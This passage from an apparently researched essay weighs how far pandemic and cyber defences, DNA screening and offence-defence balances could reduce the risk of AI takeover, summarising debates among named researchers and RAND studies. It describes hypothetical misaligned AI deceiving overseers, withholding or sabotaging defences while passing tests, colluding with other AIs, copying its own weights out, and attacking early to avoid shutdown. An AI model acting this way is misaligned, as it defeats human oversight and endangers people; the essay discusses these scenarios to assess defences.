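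### Whether anyone would notice

Withholding a defence carries some risk for the AI. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover, pointed out that people might realise the AI had missed an insight it should have had. They could then train it to stop holding back, which might even remove its misalignment. Davidson proposed a test in which OpenBrain's staff ask the AI for the 50 most promising ways to defend against catastrophe, and human experts separately draw up their own 50. A great idea that appears only on the experts' list would be some evidence that the AI is hiding something.

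Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and omit only the ones that would stop it. He compared OpenBrain's employees to the public today. Many people would like OpenAI to adopt rules that limit the concentration of power, and outside experts could list good ones. But when OpenAI does not adopt them, people do not reach a consensus that the company is dangerous, because there are innocent explanations.

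Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison depended on who was applying the pressure. A few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, while the American government and most of civil society together would have a large one. He thought that if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and ran Davidson's test, this would substantially affect the AIs. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining that the company's leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees were suspicious.

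That narrowed the dispute considerably. Kokotajlo's story depends on the leaders trusting the AI before anyone has good grounds to, and Davidson doubted that a real company would make the effort his test requires. An AI could also pass the test while withholding inventions that human experts couldn't think of, because the experts wouldn't notice that anything was missing from its list. Comparing lists wouldn't expose deliberate flaws either. One commenter in the thread imagined an AI that develops a deadly virus and then supplies filters that stop every virus except that one.

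Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, suggested that learning how to evaluate whether an AI is aligned might be the more important task. The AIs would have to prevent people from discovering a reliable method. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that AIs only somewhat smarter than humans might find it difficult, especially if they had already worked out such a method for their own use.

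Even the claim that AI would sabotage the defences therefore depends partly on background conditions. A country with its own expert laboratories, and officials willing to act on their suspicions, would be harder to fool than one that buys all its biological defences from the leading AI company. But outside experts become less useful as the AI's knowledge moves beyond what they can check.

### The lead and the time to deploy

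Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lead would be too much to overcome during very rapid AI progress. A defender six months behind might not think of the attacker's plan, or the attacker might sabotage its countermeasures. Davidson answered that both taking over and installing defences would need years of physical construction, so six months might be tolerable. They were judging the lead against different amounts of time. A defender who starts six months late misses a sixth of the preparation for an attack that takes three years to prepare, but starts after the attack if preparation takes only six weeks.

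AI could also speed up the construction itself. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo described superintelligences controlling today's robots and instructing unskilled people by phone. Such methods would speed up installing air filters as well as building drones, so the speed favours the attacker only if the attacker alone has the AI. In the same interview, he still gave roughly 25–30% odds to a better path than the takeover and extinction he expects by default.

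For the same reason, Buterin opposes a race to build one dominant AI, even a well-meaning one. If that AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody would be able to resist it. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and concludes that governments should spread AI capabilities more widely. Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI is a bad aim, but wants international control of AI development, which he thinks could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

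### Several AIs, and whether they would collude

More AIs near the frontier would help only if at least one of them were aligned with humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies are close enough to the lead to matter, and that each has a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if their chances are independent, but only 20% if all five use the same flawed method and succeed or fail together. Demski's remark about similar methods and data is a reason to expect a figure closer to 20%. Kokotajlo added that careful companies may fall behind careless ones. He expected the extra safety work to delay a company by more than three months, which was about the largest lag at which he thought a company might still be able to compete.

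If all the AIs are misaligned, their goals may still conflict. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* describes a proposal to exploit this by giving each AI a reason to betray the others and cooperate with humans, but makes a case for the AIs allying with each other instead. Finnveden agreed that misaligned superintelligences would probably find it easier to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains.

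Davidson was more hopeful, because a single AI that accepted a human offer could expose all the others. Davidson argued that humans can use courts and contracts to make promises they intend to keep, whereas AIs plotting to seize power would have to trust one another despite knowing they were all lawbreakers. An AI that was easily satisfied with limited resources might also not demand much. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that humans could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them, and that any tools it gave them for checking its honesty would have hidden flaws.

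Finnveden favoured offering deals but thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also doubted that people could judge which AI was telling the truth once the technical arguments became too hard to follow. No experiment has settled this, since nobody has observed superintelligences bargaining. But the exchange connects takeover risk to ordinary institutions, because a state can offer a potential informer more if it keeps its promises and has courts that AIs can rely on.

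Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on a balance of power among AIs. Other AIs might prevent any single one from gaining a decisive advantage, but people would then depend on those AIs, which could act together or stop following instructions. He calls the broader situation "global vulnerability", in which humans remain in control only because the AIs choose not to seek power or because efforts to restrict them succeed. He thinks we are probably heading there.

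### RAND's study of human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American national security research organisation, examines the physical limits on AI's ability to cause human extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Vermeer explains that the team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked whether it could, using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

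They judged that nuclear weapons were very unlikely to cause human extinction. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but that is too few to target everyone or contaminate all the usable farmland. Fires from a nuclear war would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could spread it rapidly around the world. The remaining obstacle would be finding another way to reach communities that isolated themselves.

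Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps at the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The AI would have to organise this production without international monitors stopping it. So two of the three cases gave the team some reason to doubt its hypothesis, although Vermeer stresses that each would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident.

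Vermeer lists four things an AI would need for any of these plans. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without humans to maintain it. The team concluded that a plan would fail if any one was missing. Hardening weapons systems and chemical plants would make it harder for an AI to gain control of them, and alert institutions would make it harder to trick people into helping. Vermeer's recommendations include fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. He opposes halting AI because people would lose its benefits. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the finding as that, for now, an AI could cause devastation but not extinction if it had enough access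 to critical systems and the authority to make decisions.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about threats to humanity, replied that RAND had studied the wrong obstacle. It argued that an AI could first take control, by force or persuasion, and would then not need to kill everyone in a single attack while they resisted. The AI could kill people over any length of time and by any method, including methods other than the three RAND considered. To illustrate how few deaths may be enough for control, the Observatory cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered.

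The reply succeeds against any use of RAND's result as reassurance about AI takeover. Isolated communities are hard to reach during a pandemic, but they have little protection against an AI that already governs the world and can search for them over decades. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who give a probability of "doom" sometimes mean extinction and sometimes collapse or loss of control. RAND's calculations concern only extinction, but they are still useful there, for instance against a claim that a nuclear war started by AI would kill everyone.

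The Dutch example supports the view that a small amount of violence can subdue one country, but it also supports Buterin's view that independent centres of power matter. The Netherlands regained its freedom in 1945 because powerful countries outside German control had kept fighting. An AI takeover would be permanent only if nobody outside its control could reverse it.

### Defenders who must obey the law

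Buterin assumes that friendly AI could defend people if it kept pace with hostile AI. Barten and Martin doubt that equal ability would be enough. They study the offence–defence balance, which is how difficult a successful attack is compared with preventing it, in a world where some AIs follow human instructions. Those AIs belong to companies or governments that have to obey the law, whereas a hostile AI can break into servers, steal money and hire people with it.

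Barten and Martin consider the legal forms that a defensive AI could take. A private security company's AI might have little authority outside its clients' networks. An AI police force could act only within its own territory and only after a crime, so it could not stop a takeover that relied entirely on legal persuasion. An AI army could act abroad but might start a war by doing so. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but they warn that these powers might threaten citizens. Defenders do have some advantages, since they can use legal funding, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Nobody knows whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages of being bound by law.

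Barten and Martin also state a "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, success in every other domain does not save the defender. For example, an AI might escape from its developer, persuade someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fire the weapon once, and threaten to fire it again.

The theorem is true almost by definition, because a domain counts as sufficient only if victory in it brings victory overall. It does not show whether any domain meets that standard, which is a factual question. The example also contains several steps, and stopping any one of them would stop the attack. The theorem is still a good warning against averaging safety across domains, because a country's excellent biological defences do not make up for terrible control of its weapons.

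Barten and Martin illustrate the hopeful case with an invented logistics AI that passes its safety tests while hiding its real aim. After deployment, it copies itself into connected systems. Separate security monitors detect unusual traffic, other tools detect its excessive use of computing power, and people disconnect it in time. The defences succeed because they are independent of the AI and because it needs computers to run on. Since the story is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often such defences would succeed. Barten and Martin's speculative ratings put attackers strongly ahead in biology and moderately ahead in cyber operations. They conclude that the overall balance remains uncertain, and that an existential threat could persist even after researchers had solved alignment.

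They also consider a "blitz", in which an AI without broad superintelligence attacks early because it is overconfident or expects its developers to shut it down. It might disable power and communications, extort money and try to survive in the confusion. Such an AI would depend heavily on existing weaknesses, so the insensitivity argument does not apply to it.

### Failure during a war or a disaster

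Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in *What failure looks like* (2019) that an irrecoverable failure would probably come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war or a natural disaster. He was describing AI systems that seek influence and already run much of the economy, but that people can still correct in normal times. A severe shock could make correction impossible.

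If Christiano is right, background conditions partly determine when control fails and perhaps whether it fails. Suppose the dangerous period lasts ten years, and each year brings a 5% chance of a shock large enough to make control fail. The chance of at least one such shock is then about 40%. Halving the annual chance to 2.5% lowers this to about 22%. Over fifty years, the same improvement lowers it only from about 92% to 72%. Preventing wars and disasters therefore helps most when people use the extra time to make the AI systems safe. If the AIs keep getting stronger, control may eventually fail even without a shock.

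Christiano's suggestion is a judgement about how such a failure would unfold, and no one has data on how often it would happen this way. It does not contradict Yudkowsky and Soares on what a vastly superior AI could do, because the AIs he describes are not yet strong enough to win without a crisis and so wait for one.

### How much rests on a decisive advantage

The argument that background conditions do not matter is strong if the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage. Such an AI can, by definition, overcome everyone else combined, so better filters or calmer diplomacy could change the result only slightly. But being superintelligent does not by definition include having this advantage. A misaligned superintelligence would have to gain it, and how quickly it could do so is disputed.

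MIRI's essay *The Problem* claims that AI tends to go far beyond human ability very soon after it can do a task at all. A critic in the comments gave chess, Go, mathematics and programming as counterexamples. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" but maintained that its basic point was sound. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but it took years to progress to them from school exercises. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves several matters unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises.

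Carlsmith thinks weaker AIs will already have reshaped the world when the first superintelligence arrives. Some will work at the company that built it, where they may have spent months improving security. Rival companies will probably have strong AIs too, unless one project has absorbed the others. It is unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over a large number of slightly weaker AIs.

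Gradual progress would not by itself make people safe. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs no smarter than humans could win if their numbers and resources rivaled those of human civilization. They would need computers, energy and factories on an enormous scale, which people would have to build or at least allow. *AI 2027* describes a similar path over several years, in which governments and companies hand their economies and armies to AIs they trust. An advantage gained this way would depend on human decisions long before it became too large to resist.

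A simple formula shows how much rests on this point. Let D be the probability that a misaligned superintelligence has a decisive advantage when it tries to take over, and s its chance of success without one. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that such an AI will exist and make the attempt, and that with a decisive advantage it succeeds 99% of the time. Then:

P(takeover) = 20% × [D × 99% + (1 − D) × s]

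The table assumes that better background conditions cut s from 30% to 20% and do nothing else. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance of a decisive advantage (D) | Risk now | Risk with better conditions | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 19.1% | 19.0% | 0.1 points |
| 50% | 12.9% | 11.9% | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 1.8 points |

Someone who puts D at 95% can reasonably dismiss such improvements as a way to prevent AI takeover, but at 50% the expected benefit is ten times as large.

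The table also holds D fixed, which Buterin would dispute. If the same conditions lowered D from 50% to 40%, the risk would fall by 2.6 points rather than one, from 12.9% to 10.3%. The conditions most likely to lower D are competition among AI developers, armed forces that do not all depend on the same AI, and governments that refuse to hand over control before they have good evidence that an AI is safe. Air filters would probably lower D much less, because an AI can become more powerful than everyone else without releasing a virus.

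## Pandemic defence

Two kinds of AI catastrophe could involve a pathogen, although an AI could also gain power without releasing one. People could misuse AI to help them make a pathogen. In an AI takeover, a hostile AI might release a pathogen, or threaten to, so that humans gave in or could no longer resist.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that his first concern is respiratory viruses that spread like Covid-19 but kill far more of the people they infect. He argues that engineered pathogens could be worse than natural ones. Scientists have already used an AI model to design viruses that infect only bacteria, and he says some of them worked better than the best natural ones.

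Clean indoor air, protective equipment such as respirators, early detection and rapid vaccines all work after a pathogen is released, whoever released it, so they are relevant to both human misuse of AI and AI takeover. Safeguards that make AI models refuse dangerous requests mainly restrain human users and offer little protection against an AI that itself wants to cause harm. DNA screening can check the customer as well as the sequence. It could hinder a hostile AI that needed synthetic DNA, but such an AI would probably be better than most criminals at passing for a legitimate customer.

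For now, an AI would also need people to do much of its laboratory work, and any of them might refuse or call the police. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says automated laboratories are rapidly reducing the need for hands-on training and may let AI run research without humans within a decade. That would remove one obstacle to a takeover by this route.

### What experts expected

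The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) gives direct estimates of the misuse risk. Bridget Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters chosen for their records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Each participant estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability.

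The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies both kept their most advanced models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and the major economies legally required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If the annual risk stayed at these levels for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without these measures and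 4% with them.

AI added 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk in that scenario, and the two measures together removed 0.85 of those points. Only DNA screening is a background condition, because AI developers control the safeguards in their own models. Screening's share of the benefit depends on how well those safeguards already work, since a novice who gets no help from a model may never order DNA. If, for illustration, the two measures were independent and equally effective, each would remove about two-thirds of the added risk on its own. Screening would then remove 0.64 points a year if models had no safeguards, but only 0.21 points if they already had them.

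These forecasts are informed opinion, and nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% by watching a single year. Most of the experts also did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so on SecureBio's test by April 2025. Moulange says that individual virologists scored 22% on questions within their own specialisms, while o3 scored about 45%.

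Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the risk for 2028 had risen to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters, their median was still 0.3%, even though they were also counting outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. The later group contained different people, who may have expected better safeguards or doubted that good test answers would help anyone much in a laboratory. Either way, 1.5% is a poor estimate of the risk. The earlier forecasts are better evidence that experts thought ordinary regulation could undo most of the harm AI might do by helping novices.

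### A trial in a real laboratory

As late as December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the existing studies as nascent and often speculative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then reported a much stronger test. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

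Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps, and 69% of them kept human cells growing, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

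AI helped novices far more when they worked only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Knowing what to do is different from being able to do it by hand, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer from a model.

The trial may overstate what a real novice could achieve, because it supplied the laboratory and the materials. But it also used models more than a year old, and Scharfman and Strahle (2026) report in *Biosecurity Strategy* that current models outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than another survey.

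Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked the later group of 77 forecasters to predict the trial's result. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Although experts had underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests, all three groups overestimated how much it would help beginners in practice.

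After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They also estimated the risk if a trial had a more worrying result, with 25% of people succeeding with AI and only 5% without it. Their median estimate was 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only roughly double the risk. This makes sense if attackers need more than skill. They must also want to kill huge numbers of people, which is rare, though Moulange points out that the Soviet Union ran a very large biological weapons programme and intended to use it in a major war. The forecasts also cover laboratory accidents, so part of the risk has nothing to do with would-be attackers.

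In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts, although people can converge on a wrong answer.

### Screening DNA orders

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the best point at which to stop someone from making a pandemic pathogen, because almost every way of engineering one relies on it. Obtaining synthetic DNA is therefore close to a required step, in the terms used earlier. But suppliers are alternatives to one another, so an attacker needs only one that does not screen orders.

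The think tank estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Its case for accepting less than 100% depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. If 80% of suppliers screened perfectly, screening would stop an attacker who chose a supplier at random four times out of five, but it wouldn't stop one who knew which suppliers to avoid.

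Screening software can also miss dangerous orders, because most of it compares each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. Moulange describes an experiment in which Microsoft researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign a toxin on a computer, and the altered sequences got past the checks. The researchers never made the toxin, so nobody knows whether the new versions would have worked, and disguising a whole virus would be much harder. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) notes that the researchers also helped fix the gap. But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* concludes that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms.

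In the United States, presidents Biden and Trump both issued executive orders that made federal funding conditional on buying from DNA suppliers that screen orders. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls instead for a legal requirement, with the same rules in every country and a central system to spot suspicious patterns across orders. The Belfer Center at Harvard also wants screening to cover private-sector orders. The United States, where much of the industry is based, therefore still lacks the legal requirement that helped bring the experts' forecast down to 0.4%.

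### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026, RAND published nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, they aim to control access to dangerous information, keep attackers from getting materials, detect signs of misuse early, and deter would-be attackers. Steph Guerra, who led the work, suggests tiered access to biological data, so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets that would be most useful for making weapons. RAND also wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warnings, because a pattern may be visible only in the combined warnings.

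The team considered six kinds of attacker, from an individual with few resources to a state whose science is nearly as strong as that of the United States. ScholarPeer reports that lack of information or materials might stop a lone attacker. A state can usually get both, but it is easier to deter because it has more to lose. Some ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, because they care little about the consequences.

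RAND counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. A government has less reason to start an epidemic if it expects its enemy to contain the disease quickly, especially if the attacker's own population might suffer more. Preparedness could thus reduce attacks as well as deaths. It would not deter people who wanted to kill as many people as possible and did not mind failing.

The measures apply to attacks at least ten times as bad as Covid-19 and focus on preventing the release of a pathogen. Several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. The hardest would take more than four years to put in place, which is a long time in AI, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022.

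### How much clean air and testing could do

If prevention fails, the course of an epidemic depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

In his response to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin estimated how much three kinds of defence could reduce the transmission of a disease. Cleaner air might cut it by a factor of 4. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected might cut it by a factor of 3, if those people then stayed away from others. Strengthening the immune defences of the nose and lungs might cut it by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18. A reproduction number of 3 would drop to about 0.17, and the disease would die out. Buterin thinks that such a reduction would stop even measles.

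His numbers are rough guesses, and they assume that the defences are present wherever people infect one another. If they cover only a share *c* of transmission, then:

new reproduction number = old reproduction number × [(1 − c) + c/18]

Covering half of transmission lowers a reproduction number of 3 to about 1.6, so the disease still spreads. Stopping it takes about 71% coverage. The table gives results for other diseases, including one with a reproduction number of 15, typical of measles.

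| Reproduction number without defences | With half of transmission covered | Coverage needed to stop growth | Coverage needed if protection were perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 71% | 67% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 88% | 83% |
| 15 | 7.9 | 99% | 93% |

Making the defences perfect would barely lower the coverage needed. For a disease with a reproduction number of 3, a package that cut transmission by a factor of five instead of 18 would still be enough at 83% coverage. Once the technology is fairly good, it is usually better to install it in more places than to improve it further. Coverage here means the share of transmission, not of buildings. If people catch half of their infections at home, filtering the air in every office and school cannot reach 71% coverage.

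The formula also assumes that all three defences cover the same half of transmission. If each instead covered its own randomly chosen half, the reproduction number would fall from 3 to about 1.04, almost low enough to stop the epidemic. The gaps would probably overlap, however, because a poor country that cannot afford air filters may also be unable to afford constant testing.

Partial coverage can still slow an outbreak. If each round of infection takes five days, an outbreak with a reproduction number of 3 grows from 100 new infections per round to a million in about 42 days. At 1.6 it takes about 100 days, which gives scientists two more months to make a vaccine. But an outbreak can be large even when the reproduction number is below 1. At 0.9, each person infected at the start leads to ten infections in all, counting their own, so a hostile AI that infected many people directly could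 do great harm.

Early detection also helps against diseases that spread before they cause symptoms. Current environmental tests mostly look for known genetic sequences. Buterin wants systems that read all the genetic material in a sample and flag anything new. These would make it hard for a slow-acting biological weapon to spread worldwide unnoticed, but they would help only if people acted on the warnings.

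### Where deployment stands

Buterin accepts that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline unless advanced AI speeds up their installation. Scharfman and Strahle, writing in October 2026, judge current defences inadequate. They say the necessary measures exist, but there are no teams to set priorities and deploy them. They also point out that AI can improve much faster than anyone can build physical infrastructure. The world is therefore probably a long way from 71% coverage, and the gap between attack and defence could grow.

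Safeguards in AI models have advanced further, because a company can add them without rebuilding anything. Anthropic, for instance, has withheld protein design and some other biological research abilities from general users of its most capable model. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that the company recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that people try to get such help, although a company cannot count the attempts it fails to notice. One company's safeguards also do not prevent misuse of a capable model that anyone can download and modify.

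### From epidemics to extinction or takeover

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000. RAND's threshold of ten times Covid-19 is much closer to civilizational scale, though extinction would be worse still. Even if the two measures in the 2025 survey cut the frequency of the smaller epidemics by 68%, from 1.25% to 0.4% a year, they could cut the frequency of the largest ones by much less.

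An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that poorly equipped attackers account for 1 percentage point of the original 1.25% annual risk of an epidemic, and that 1% of their epidemics reach civilizational scale. States and other capable attackers account for the remaining 0.25 points, and 20% of their epidemics reach that scale. The annual risk of a catastrophe is then 0.06%. Now suppose that screening and model safeguards stop 85% of the poorly equipped attackers but none of the capable ones. The total risk of an epidemic falls to 0.4%, as in the survey, but the risk of a catastrophe falls by only about a seventh, to about 0.05%. RAND's finding that denying information and materials mostly fails against states is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

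Clean air and respirators should carry over better to AI-made pandemics, because they interrupt the spread of a disease whoever made it. They are also hard to sabotage remotely. A stored respirator works without a network connection, whereas a hostile AI might disable a vaccine factory or falsify a detection system's readings. People can already buy filters and respirators, so the worry that AI would withhold the best defences applies less to them than to future inventions.

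A defence that protects even a small part of humanity could do a lot to prevent extinction, since RAND's earlier study found that isolated communities would be one of the last obstacles to killing everyone. An AI seeking only to take control might need just an epidemic bad enough to paralyse governments for a few weeks, or a believable threat of one. Pandemic defences would make such a threat less frightening, but they would have to work quickly and protect the people who run governments, armies and power grids.

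Under the earlier formula for alternative means of attack, the benefit also depends on how likely the AI's other options are to fail. Suppose better defences cut a biological attack's chance of success from 50% to 25%. If the AI's other options have a 60% chance of all failing, its overall chance of success falls by 15 percentage points. If they have only a 10% chance of all failing, because the AI can almost certainly win by hacking or persuasion, its overall chance falls by only 2.5 points.

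## Cyber defence

Pandemic defences could be less useful against a hostile AI because it could hack computer systems instead. Hacking may also be a step that an AI cannot avoid, because one that acts against its developer's wishes will usually try to run on machines that the developer cannot watch or switch off. Secure data centres and cloud accounts make that step harder. As an earlier example showed, hindering a necessary step can help far more than weakening one of several possible attacks. Secure networks at banks, laboratories and weapons sites also limit what an escaped AI, or a person using AI, could seize.

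Security protects the models too. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The thief might be a criminal group, a foreign government, or the model itself, copying its weights to an outside machine. The same barriers apply to the model, but it starts inside the developer's systems.

An attack on infrastructure can also set off a wider crisis. If a power grid fails, hospitals, payments and telephones may fail with it, and a government that wrongly blames a rival state may retaliate. Better security makes such a crisis less likely whether the attacker is a person or an AI. But it does little once people have given the AI access, as when a company gives an AI agent the administrator passwords for its network.

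### Why searching for flaws can help either side

In computing, the offence–defence balance depends heavily on software flaws, which attackers exploit and defenders repair. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that public knowledge of code helps defenders more than hackers. Flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of them can change the code. By contrast, an army would gain much less by publishing the location of its land mines. However, Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tools for detecting flaws may also help attackers find and exploit them.

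According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a 2019 study by AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attacker tends to benefit if total investment is low and the defender if it is high.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share *p* of them, independently of each other. If defenders repair a share *r* of the flaws they find before anyone uses them, then:

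flaws that attackers can use = 100 × p × (1 − r × p)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair 80% | Defenders repair half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better search tools at first raise the number of usable flaws from 9 to 25, because attackers find more and defenders still miss half. As the tools improve further, the number falls almost to zero. If defenders repair only half of what they find, it never falls. The turning point comes at *p* = 1/(2*r*), where *p* is the chance that each side finds a given flaw and *r* is the share of found flaws that defenders repair. If *r* is one half or less, better searching helps attackers until both sides find everything. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly notes that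 Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies invest in defence. A small hospital with old computers and no security staff may not make that investment.

The chance of a break-in also need not fall in proportion to the number of usable flaws, since one flaw may be enough if there is no other barrier behind it. Cutting the number from 25 to 9 might therefore do little to stop a skilled attacker, while cutting it from 9 to zero could help a lot.

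Vitalik Buterin's claim that computer security will eventually favour the defender implies that the world will reach the bottom of the first column. A program has a limited number of flaws, its owner can search it before release, and a single repair protects everyone who installs it. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence unit, expect the current surge in reported flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, which fits Buterin's view. But people and AI systems keep writing new code, and finding bugs doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords or deceiving employees. Even if Buterin is right about the long run, the world has to pass through the middle rows of the table first, and an AI takeover during that period could be permanent.

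*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence in either case. That is reasonable advice for choosing policies, but an estimate of risk depends heavily on how far ahead the attackers are. If they are far enough ahead, a slightly better defence will still fail.

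### The adaptation buffer

If better tools help attackers first, defenders need a head start. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests they might get one from the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and spreading widely. Training the world's best model costs more and more, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

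In cybersecurity, preparing could mean teaching power and water companies what attacks to expect, building the newest models' abilities into common security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by keeping frontier models private for a time and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She opposes trying to stop these capabilities from ever spreading, because enforcement would have to become more invasive as the necessary hardware became cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that societies should reduce the expected harm from a capability once it has spread.

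The value of a longer buffer depends on how long the defences take:

time exposed = time needed to install defences − length of the buffer

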